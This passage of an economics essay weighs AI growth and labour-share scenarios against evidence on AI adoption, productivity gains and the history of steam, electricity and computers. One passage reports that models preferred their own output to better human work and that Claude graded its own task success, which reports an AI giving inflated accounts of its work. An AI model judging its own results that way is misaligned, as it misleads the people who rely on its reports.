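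Jones and Tonetti project a very different labour share from Anthropic's. In their main case, capital's share stays around 36 or 37 percent even while growth accelerates, so workers keep a little over 60 percent. Machines take over more tasks, which raises capital's share. But the tasks they already do keep getting cheaper, and people spend a smaller part of their income on them, which lowers it. Anthropic's model mostly leaves out this second effect.

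In their model, the labour share in the very long run depends on the last few percent of tasks. It falls to zero if machines can eventually do everything, but rises towards 100 percent if 3 percent of tasks always need a person, because those tasks become the only scarce thing in the economy. In the second case, growth falls back towards half a percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. At the historical speed of automation, it would take about 75 years before anyone could tell from growth figures which outcome was coming.

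### Research that improves AI

Korinek, lead author on Anthropic's paper, also co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model with much faster growth. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one area of research helps others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, which run better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns to research work against both loops, and growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger.

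This is nearly the same condition as in Jones and Tonetti's model, but the feedback loops start out much stronger. AI does all software research from the beginning, along with 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, output becomes infinite within six years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

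According to Davidson and colleagues, weak links don't prevent this result if automation advances fast enough. For example, a laboratory that automates everything except physical experiments soon spends most of its time waiting for them, unless AI learns to run them too. The simulation can't show when software research will be fully automated. Even if companies achieved this in 2027, the six years would end after 2030, though growth would pick up before then.

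Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built GATE in 2025, a model that relies more on investment. In GATE, more computing power lets AI do more of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for still more computing power. Korinek and colleagues name GATE as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario, but in their own model more investment doesn't let AI do more work.

Growth can also accelerate sharply without automated research. Trammell and Korinek review a case in which machines do all the work. Output then grows as fast as the machines can copy themselves, or faster if each generation is better than the last, and the labour share falls towards zero. They are less sure about automating research alone, which may not be enough to accelerate growth this way if something else limits research.

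Trammell and Korinek argue that limits on land, energy and minerals would prevent infinite output but still allow growth many times faster than today's. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income today. In a standard model where that share stays at 5 percent and machines do everything else, technology that improves by 1 percent a year supports growth of 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent now.

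### Whether spending moves to human services

Most models with full automation predict that the labour share will fall to zero, but they assume that customers don't care whether a person did the work. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, thinks many do care, as he explained in a discussion with the economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas calls services in which the human is part of the value the relational sector, and argues that it could include far more than ballet dancers. AI might do a doctor's paperwork and make the diagnosis, while patients still pay for a doctor to explain it and comfort them. As AI makes everything else cheap, people could spend more of their income on such services, much as they spent more of it on services when machines made goods cheap.

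Imas and his co-authors tested part of this by having people pay real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people paid much more if they thought a person had made it than if they thought AI had. When there were 500 copies, they paid much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI print. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. If so, the premium may disappear when goods are mass-produced, so it would support more jobs in personal services than in making things. The experiment tested only art prints, though, so it shows little about how much people would pay for a human accountant.

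Trammell expects new kinds of products to absorb the money instead. He imagines a Mongolian several centuries ago who knew only horses, yogurt and yurts. This person might have predicted that automation would soon give people enough of all three, and that they would spend the rest of their income on singers. But people have since invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. If AI keeps producing new things worth buying, human services may stay a small part of the economy however much people value them.

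Trammell also argues that people who soon have all the machine-made goods they want will save less than people who want to keep building, for example to explore space. The second group will therefore eventually own most of the wealth, and nearly all their spending will go to capital. Trammell calls a rising capital share his central prediction but accepts that "it could go either way". Imas agrees that labour's share could fall to zero if new machine-made products appear fast enough, and complains that nobody has the consumer demand data needed to settle the question.

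A falling labour share would not necessarily make human work worthless. Trammell and Korinek note that horses and sailboats do a much smaller share of transport than they once did, but total spending on them has not approached zero. Workers could likewise earn as much as today from a tiny share of a huge economy. The labour share would stay constant through an explosion in growth only by coincidence. In Trammell and Korinek's example, machines build more machines without human help, while machines and people always account for the same proportions of the cost of consumer goods. They set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

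All this matters more for later decades than for 2030. In Anthropic's scenarios, AI can't do physical work, so an electrician's labour stays scarce whether or not customers prefer a human.

### The assumptions that separate the models

| Assumption | Slower growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks AI can affect | About a fifth, with smaller savings on the hard ones (Acemoglu) | Half or more (Aghion and Bunel; Anthropic's extreme scenario) |
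| How quickly people adopt it | Rules and liability hold it back (OECD) | Investors fund what works (Goldman Sachs) |
| Weak links | They last for decades (Jones and Tonetti) | Automation removes them fast enough (Davidson and colleagues) |
| Research | It grows only in line with GDP (Anthropic's model) | AI does the research that improves AI (Davidson and colleagues; GATE) |

The first two rows explain most of the differences between projections for 2030. Weak links matter less over a period this short, unless AI becomes close to free. The factor in the research row could outweigh the others, but only if companies automate most AI research within the next year or two.

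To test some of these assumptions, AI Frontiers proposes tracking AI use in health care and other heavily regulated industries, which would show whether institutions are holding AI back. It also proposes checking whether scientific output rises with computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

Its test for the first row is less convincing. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses and tradespeople keep theirs, AI Frontiers would take that as evidence for Acemoglu, because AI would be automating only easy tasks. But in Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay also falls in cognitive jobs and rises in other occupations, because AI does so much cognitive work. A widening pay gap would fit both views. Measuring how many tasks people use AI for, and how much it saves them, would distinguish between them more directly.

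## What has been measured about AI at work

Korinek and colleagues use five inputs to describe AI in mid-2026. They took only one, affected tasks, more or less directly from data, and chose the other four with some help from surveys, trials and history. All the values for 2030 are assumptions.

| Input | Value in mid-2026 | Where it comes from | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 14% | Measured from the use of Claude in late 2025 | Points higher |
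| Diffusion | 10% | Assumed, starting from a measured share of firms | Rising at about the substantial scenario's speed |
| Gain per task | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.45 | Assumed, within the range of field trials | Probably higher for well-specified work |
| Automation share | 50, 75 or 90% | 50 and 75% match usage logs; 90% is assumed | Higher in coding tools, unclear elsewhere |
| Reinstatement | 0.5, 0.25 or 0 | Assumed; 0.5 comes from past technologies | None from AI so far |

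### Affected tasks

The 14 percent comes from "observed exposure", a measure that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory introduced for Anthropic in March 2026. They start from the tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. A task counts only if outside researchers judged in 2023 that a language model could make it at least twice as fast, and if people's use of Claude for it at work reaches a minimum level. It then counts fully if people hand it over to Claude and half if they work on it with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory average the results for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take more time.

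Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. The overall average is 14 percent, with an average of 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others.

Observed exposure measures what people already use AI for, so it is a low estimate of what AI can do. In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33 percent, but the 2023 ratings put 94 percent of the work within reach of a language model. The raters also thought a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw anyone use Claude for this, perhaps because of legal limits or the need for special software.

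Counting joint work at half weight lowers the estimate further and fits badly into a model that has a separate input for automation. If half of the use were joint work, counting it fully would raise the estimate from 14 percent to almost 19, nearly the modest scenario's value for 2030. Even the extreme scenario's 50 percent is within what the raters thought possible in 2023, when language models were far weaker.

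Claude's users are also unlike the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use, but only 3.4 percent of US jobs. Food preparation accounts for 8.8 percent of jobs and 0.7 percent of conversations. They built ten versions of an exposure score like Anthropic's, each with usage data from a different period or product, and used each version to estimate how exposure related to employment after 2022. The estimates differed by a factor of up to 1.9, and switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the sign. Reweighting the usage data to match the workforce removed 93 percent of the estimated effect for Claude and 42 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, whose users are more typical.

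These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses Claude data to show which occupations AI is hurting. They matter less for the economy-wide average of 14 percent. The more likely error in that average is that tasks in poorly represented occupations count as zero because people in those occupations use other AI products or use Claude too rarely to reach the minimum.

Later evidence suggests that AI use at work is spreading, though some of that evidence is weak. In January 2026, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations, up from 36 percent in earlier work. But the newer figure pools several rounds of data, so it was very unlikely to fall. Counting tasks can also mislead, because some tasks take much more time than others. Data entry workers use Claude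 for only two of their nine tasks, but one of those takes up most of their day. Microbiologists use it for half of theirs, but not for the laboratory work that takes the most time.

In spring 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work AI could already do entirely on its own, and linked about 9,700 of the answers to usage data. Respondents gave higher shares than their occupations' observed exposure would suggest, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. They are not typical workers, since about 30 percent have computer or mathematical jobs and Anthropic left out people who rarely use Claude.

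### Diffusion

The US Census Bureau has the best data on how many firms use AI. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7 percent of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, about 10 percent did (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead, a change the Federal Reserve (2026) also flags in its chart of the data. The share then jumped to about 18 percent, mostly because of the new wording.

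Korinek and colleagues define diffusion as the share of cases in which people use AI on a task that it can affect. The survey, by contrast, counts a firm as a user even if AI only writes its advertisements. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports results from a supplement to the survey. It finds that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, but 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Korinek and colleagues reason that firm shares therefore overstate use, and they set diffusion at 10 percent without giving a calculation.

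If the firms that use AI employ 32 percent of workers, diffusion of 10 percent implies that people in those firms use it in nearly a third of the cases where it could help. That sounds high for firms that use AI in only a few functions. But the model always multiplies diffusion by the share of tasks affected, and the result is that AI does about 2 percent of cognitive work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Executives probably use it more than most office workers do, so 2 percent for cognitive work as a whole is plausible.

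Newer surveys show AI adoption speeding up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it six months later. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey of late September and early October 2026. About two thirds of that rise came after early May. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison finds that an average of 40.7 percent used AI over the latest six surveys.

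Firms have also become better at predicting their own AI use. TechInformed describes a BEA paper that compares firms' expectations with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

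In the Census series, the share of firms using AI rose between November 2025 and October 2026 along an S-curve with a speed of about 0.50 a year, assuming a ceiling of 100 percent. That is almost exactly the pace of diffusion in the model's substantial scenario, 0.51, compared with 0.23 in the modest scenario and 0.74 in the extreme. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a firm that starts using AI this year may use it for very little. If existing users are also finding more uses for it, diffusion is rising faster than the share of firms.

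Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, reports much higher adoption because it measures the share of its own business customers that pay for AI products. That share was 56.8 percent in October 2026, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) wrongly describes Ramp's September figure as "more than half of all businesses", though the data cover only Ramp's customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that payment data also miss free tools and include unused subscriptions. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, the share was higher still, with nearly nine in ten respondents reporting regular AI use at their organisations, but more than a third of respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

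The input could also be based on individual workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. That is more than twice the Census share of firms using AI at the time, partly because large firms employ so many people and partly because some workers use AI even though their employers have not adopted it.

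Ramp's data are more useful for showing how unevenly businesses use AI. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while firms in the top 1 percent typically spend $10,200. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, which suggests that heavy use is starting to spread beyond programming.

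Total AI spending rose by 1.65 percent in October. The average price per token, the unit in which AI companies charge for text, fell by 21 percent in a month. Firms could therefore use considerably more AI for nearly the same money, which makes total spending a poor measure of how far AI use has spread.

### Gain per task

Korinek and colleagues start the gain per task at 0.30 to 0.45, in line with field trials and results at firms unusually advanced in using AI. In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory list randomised trials in which AI cut the time for a task by 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and mention that some trials found AI made people slower. In logarithms, the four savings are 0.82, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.15. The starting values are near the middle of these results, and the 0.80 that the extreme scenario reaches in 2030 is close to the largest.

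Tamkin and McCrory's own estimate is much higher. They had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task took with Claude and how long it would have taken a professional without AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude's estimates imply that AI cut the time by about 80 percent. This is a logarithmic gain of 1.6, four to five times the starting values in the scenarios.

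Claude's time estimates were checked against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times. The correlation was 0.50 for estimates by the developers, who knew the projects. Claude's estimates are therefore informative about which tasks take longer, but it tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The check also covers only the time tasks take without AI.

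The estimated time saving is probably too high. It leaves out the time a user spends after the conversation checking the result, correcting it or starting again. If a lawyer gets a draft in five minutes but then spends an hour verifying its citations, the real saving is much smaller than the estimate. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well.

### From time saved to productivity growth

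Tamkin and McCrory turned the time savings into an estimate for the whole economy by applying Hulten's theorem, as Acemoglu did:

1. They matched the conversations to tasks in the government's list and calculated the gain for each task, in logarithms. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample got a gain of zero.
2. They weighted each task by the share of working time it takes up in its occupation, which they also had Claude estimate. For programmers, writing and maintaining code came to 23 percent.
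3. They weighted each occupation by its share of all US wages and added everything up, which gave a rise in labour productivity of about 18 percent.
4. They assumed that it would take ten years for everyone to use AI in this way, so the gain comes to 1.8 percentage points a year.

Software developers account for about a fifth of the total. The calculation understates the result by holding AI at its late-2025 level for the whole decade and overstates it by assuming that every worker adopts AI, so Tamkin and McCrory don't offer the result as a forecast. The result is proportional to the gain per task, so replacing 1.6 with the substantial scenario's starting value of 0.35 would reduce the 1.8 points to about 0.4.

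In January 2026, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million conversations. To account for failures, they had Claude judge whether each task had succeeded and multiplied the time savings by the success rates. They did the same for Anthropic's programming interface (API), which companies use to connect their own software to Claude.

| Extra labour productivity growth, points a year for ten years | Chat | API |
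|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Counting failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Counting failures and weak links within each job | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The last row uses an elasticity of 0.5, the same value as in Anthropic's scenarios.

The first row matches the earlier 1.8 points by design, so it isn't an independent replication. Appel and colleagues had ten times as many conversations, in which many more rare tasks turned up, and they had to decide how often a task must appear before it counts. They chose the cut-off that reproduced the earlier figure. When they included every task with at least 15 conversations, the result was about 5 points a year. The choice of cut-off therefore matters more than the correction for failures, and the data don't show which cut-off is right. A task that appears 15 times in a million conversations may be one that AI does well but few people have tried, or one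 where AI rarely helps.

Even so, 1.0 to 1.2 points a year isn't far from the substantial scenario, in which cheaper work adds about 1.4 points a year on the same basis between mid-2026 and 2030. The gain per task is much smaller in that scenario, but the share of tasks that AI can affect rises from 14 to 30 percent, whereas Tamkin and McCrory held AI's abilities fixed.

The success rates date from November 2025, when API requests succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of tasks that would take five hours or more. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a similar correction today would probably be smaller.

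### Automation share

Appel and colleagues classify a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, for example by asking for a translation. They classify it as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude or asks for explanations. In chat, automation rose from 41 percent of conversations in January 2025 to about 49 percent in August, then fell to 45 percent in November. On the API, about three quarters of use looks like automation. The modest scenario's 50 percent is therefore close to the share in chat, and the substantial scenario's 75 percent is close to the share on the API.

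The overall automation share depends on which AI products people use. By June 2026, Anthropic found that long, largely independent sessions made up a growing part of Claude's use, especially in Claude Code, a tool mainly for programming. People gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. Producing a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but a single human instruction in Claude Code. If work keeps moving to such tools, the automation share will rise even if nobody changes how they use chat.

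*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports survey data in which 66 percent of firms that use AI say they use it only to augment workers' tasks. This gives a different impression from the logs but doesn't contradict them, because the remaining third of firms could include the heaviest users and account for most of the activity.

Ramp's data also show little sign of AI working around the clock. If AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) ran continuously, Sunday would account for about 14 percent of a week's use. Sunday's share instead fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The evidence that employees start the work is stronger than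 the evidence that they supervise it, because an employee can give an agent a day's work on Tuesday morning and not look at it again until Wednesday, which would count as automation in the model.

None of these sources supports an automation share of 90 percent today, which the extreme scenario assumes from mid-2026 on. The error has little effect on that scenario's early results because AI still does so little of the economy's work. A bigger problem for all three scenarios is that automation in the model means income moves from workers to owners of capital, while the logs show only who did the task, not what happened to the worker's pay. If an employee delegates a report to Claude and keeps the same salary, the task has been automated, but so far the only income that has moved to capital is the subscription fee.

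### Tests on whole projects

Most jobs combine many tasks, so AI could do well on each task and still fail to deliver a finished piece of work. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Evaluators judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 percent. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met it on about 21 percent.

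The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months is the strongest evidence that the mid-2026 values for AI's abilities are already too low. It is also relevant to the automation share, because the agents complete these projects without a professional's help. But freelance projects are easier to hand over than most work, because the client has already written down what is wanted and the freelancer doesn't need to know the company well.

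Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research, which depend more on judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

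An average of 82 percent with no full successes suggests that an employee would still have to finish the job. This fits augmentation better than automation, and the gain depends on how long finishing takes. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's productivity estimates, because Claude judged whether Claude had succeeded.

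METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

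Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios two months before METR's estimate, and their model does not account for AI's research work leading to better AI. Anyone who accepts the estimate should therefore choose steeper paths for affected tasks and the gain per task, at least for work that people can specify clearly. The estimate gives no reason to raise diffusion, which depends on how quickly firms outside the AI industry change how they work.

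## Growth and adoption in past technological change

Steam engines, electric motors and computers all made firms change how they work, and economic historians have estimated how much growth resulted. At its peak, steam added about 0.4 percentage points a year to British growth. Computers added about 1.8 points a year to US growth in the late 1990s. AI would add 3.4 points in the last year of Anthropic's substantial scenario and more than 13 in the last year of its extreme scenario.

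### Steam, electricity and computers in the growth accounts

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, adds up the gains from firms having more steam engines per worker and from each unit of power becoming cheaper. The second gain is calculated much as in Hulten's theorem. The annual cost of a steam horsepower to a Lancashire textile mill fell from about £7.90 in 1870 to £4 in 1910, in 1900 prices. British firms were using about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so they saved £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that comes to 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. More engines per worker added another 0.09 points, and railways added 0.07.

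For computers, Crafts uses the same method with figures from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, which also cover software and telecoms equipment.

| Technology | Period | Points added to growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
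| Computers and communications, US | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computers and communications, US | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computers and communications, US | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |
| AI, US, modest scenario | 2029 | 0.4 |
| AI, US, substantial scenario | 2029 | 3.4 |
| AI, US, extreme scenario | 2029 | 13.4 |

In the modest scenario, AI adds about as much in 2029 as steam did at its peak, and less than a quarter of what computers added in the late 1990s. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likens this scenario's gains to the internet's economic impact. That comparison understates the impact of the internet, or at least of the computing boom it was part of.

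The rows for AI and for the older technologies don't measure quite the same thing. The AI scenarios compare the economy with how it would grow without AI. Crafts warns that growth accounting can't do this for steam or computers, because without railways some of the money would have gone into other investments. But the estimates also leave out indirect benefits. For example, better steam engines after 1860 let manufacturers gather in larger towns, and nobody has a good estimate of what that was worth. The comparison is also slightly tilted towards computers, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and historians can't do the same for steam engines. This adds a bit under 0.2 points to the figures for computers, which explains only a small part of the gap.

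Electricity's effect on growth is harder to separate from that of the changes that came with it. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared electricity's contribution to American growth between 1899 and 1929 with those of steam and computers, and concluded that the contribution of computers was already relatively large before 1995. Jones shows that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, including the decades in which electricity spread. Electricity could therefore have added 2 points a year on average over those decades only if nothing else contributed.

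*Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares manufacturing in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early 20th century. It finds no general productivity boost from electric power, and the gains varied widely from country to country. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) argues that electricity and mass consumption created an entirely different world in the fifty years after 1870, yet the statistics for that period show no extreme growth rates.

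### The substantial scenario and the 1990s boom

The substantial scenario's growth of 5.4 percent in its last year may not sound far above the 4.7 percent reached in the best year of the 1990s boom. The economist Diane Coyle makes a similar comparison in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), crediting broadband internet with raising growth by about one percentage point in the late 1990s, to around 5 percent.

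The gap between the substantial scenario and the 1990s boom is much wider per worker, because a good part of the growth in the 1990s came from more people working. Output per hour in US business rose by 2.4 percent a year from 1996 to 2001, according to the figures Crafts uses. In the substantial scenario, the labour force grows by a third of a percent a year and unemployment rises, so output per worker has to grow by more than 5 percent a year, about twice as fast as in the boom.

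The US economy has grown faster in single years, such as 1984 and 2021, but both followed recessions, so firms could rehire unemployed workers and restart idle plants. The substantial scenario starts with hardly any of this slack.

### How long firms took to adopt new technology

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam did not catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until around 1830, when steam engines still made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. Early engines were inefficient, and water remained cheap. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a mid-19th-century high-pressure engine did with 5. In 1870, mining and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts the peak of steam's effect on growth about a hundred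 years after Watt's invention.

The economic historian Paul David found that electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building to suit the work.

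Such delays have been common. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster. But adoption can also be very quick. Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957) fitted S-curves to American farmers' use of hybrid seed. In Iowa, the seed's share of the corn acreage rose from about a tenth to nine tenths in four to five years.

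Anthropic's model uses the same kind of S-curve for diffusion. The next table shows how many years each scenario's rise in diffusion would take at the speeds of earlier technologies. The steam row uses steam's share of all British power, which rose from just under half in 1830 to 90 percent in 1870.

| Speed of adoption | 10 to 20% (modest) | 10 to 40% (substantial) | 10 to 60% (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
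| Steam in Britain, 1830–70 | 14 years | 31 years | 45 years |
| Share of US firms using AI, 2025–26 | 1.6 years | 3.6 years | 5.2 years |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, 1930s | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Time available in the scenarios | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |

Hybrid seed in Iowa is a precedent for the diffusion in even the extreme scenario, but a poor one for most office work. A farmer could try the seed on one field, see the difference at harvest and change nothing else about the farm. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to change who checks the decisions, who is liable for mistakes and what the claims staff do. That looks more like rearranging a factory. But AI doesn't need new buildings, and it reaches firms over connections they already have. It is also improving much faster than steam engines did. The long delays for steam are therefore weak evidence against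 the substantial scenario. David's 40-year delay for electricity is stronger evidence, because much of it came from the need to reorganise work, which better motors alone couldn't remove.

In the scenarios, AI's share of all labour tasks rises even faster than diffusion, because the range of affected tasks grows too. AI automates about 0.4 percent of labour's tasks a year in the modest scenario, a bit over 2 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that past automation averaged 1.7 percent a year. The comparison is loose, but it puts the substantial scenario close to the historical rate.

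The substantial scenario still produces far more growth than normal because Korinek and colleagues add AI's effect to a no-AI path that already grows by 2 percent a year. That 2 percent includes the effects of ordinary automation, so they in effect assume that ordinary automation continues and AI adds to it. Jones raises a gloomier possibility, that the great inventions of the past kept growth from slowing and AI might be the latest to keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. AI's contribution could then be as large as in the scenario's early years, but growth without AI would be below 2 percent, so headline growth would hardly change.

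### Why computing stayed a small part of income

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to work by Jones cited in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Yet a chart by Jones shows that information technology's share of US value added stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent from 1985 to 2025.

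Computing's share of income is its price times the quantity people use, divided by GDP. When the price falls, the share falls unless people use proportionally more. Suppose the relative price of computing for some task falls by 99 percent and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in Anthropic's model. People then use ten times as much computing for that task but spend only a tenth as much on it. To keep computing's share of income constant, people would have to use it for ten times as many tasks. Roughly this happened as computers spread from payrolls to word processing to phones, and each use in turn became a trivial expense.

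A small share of output also limits how much a technology can add to growth. From 1996 to 2001, the US industry producing computers and communications equipment made up 2.5 percent of business output. The figures in Crafts imply that its productivity rose by about 31 percent a year, but at that share of output this added only 0.77 percentage points to annual growth. The rest of computing's contribution came from other firms buying the equipment.

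In Anthropic's scenarios, AI gets around this limit by taking over work that already costs a lot. In the substantial scenario, the tasks AI automates account for about 4.3 percent of national income in 2030, after their price has fallen, up from about 0.5 percent in mid-2026. Computers and communications equipment earned an average of 3.3 percent of US business income in 1974–90 and 5.3 percent in the early 1990s, roughly four decades after the first commercial computers. AI's share would have to grow by most of that amount in three and a half years. In the extreme scenario, it reaches about 11 percent, a level computing has never reached.

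Coyle expects AI to become an essential but small part of the economy, as older technologies have. In the mid-19th century, people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of UK GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although the economy couldn't function without either. She expects growth to shift to whatever stays scarce, such as trust and human relationships. This is a good argument about AI's eventual place in the economy, but it is less helpful for 2030, because a technology can add a lot to growth while it spreads and still end up as a small part of the economy.

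GDP also misses some of the benefit when something becomes nearly free. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* cites the economist Martin Feldstein, who noted in 2017 that telecoms' share of GDP had hardly changed even though a smartphone could do far more than the biggest computers of the 1960s. Some uses of AI may cancel each other out. If every company uses AI to make its advertising more persuasive, none gains an advantage and customers are no better off.

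### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Ben Moll and Alex Imas apply similar reasoning to the double-digit growth that many people in AI companies expect. Imas works at Google DeepMind, so he has no obvious professional reason to play AI down, though both write in a personal capacity. They are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do. Their doubt is about timing, and they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. (Moll has also bet money on growth staying below 15 percent through 2033.)

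Moll and Imas suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Doubling their income in 15 years takes only 4.7 percent a year. This comparison is the main support for Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent, which they don't derive from a model and present as a reasonable starting point, not a forecast. The baseline is hardly pessimistic, because if growth rose steadily from 2 percent today, it would have to pass 7 percent by the end of the 15 years for income to double. The substantial scenario averages a little over 4 percent until 2030, so two of the best-known critics of double-digit growth consider something like it plausible for a much longer period.

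They accept that standard growth theory allows much more. In an ordinary textbook model, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines replace the workers, that limit disappears and growth can explode. For this to happen in practice, Moll and Imas say, five assumptions all have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy. Steam was still concentrated in a few industries a century after Watt. Jones gives a more recent example in self-driving cars, which have needed more than 20 years since a famous desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005.
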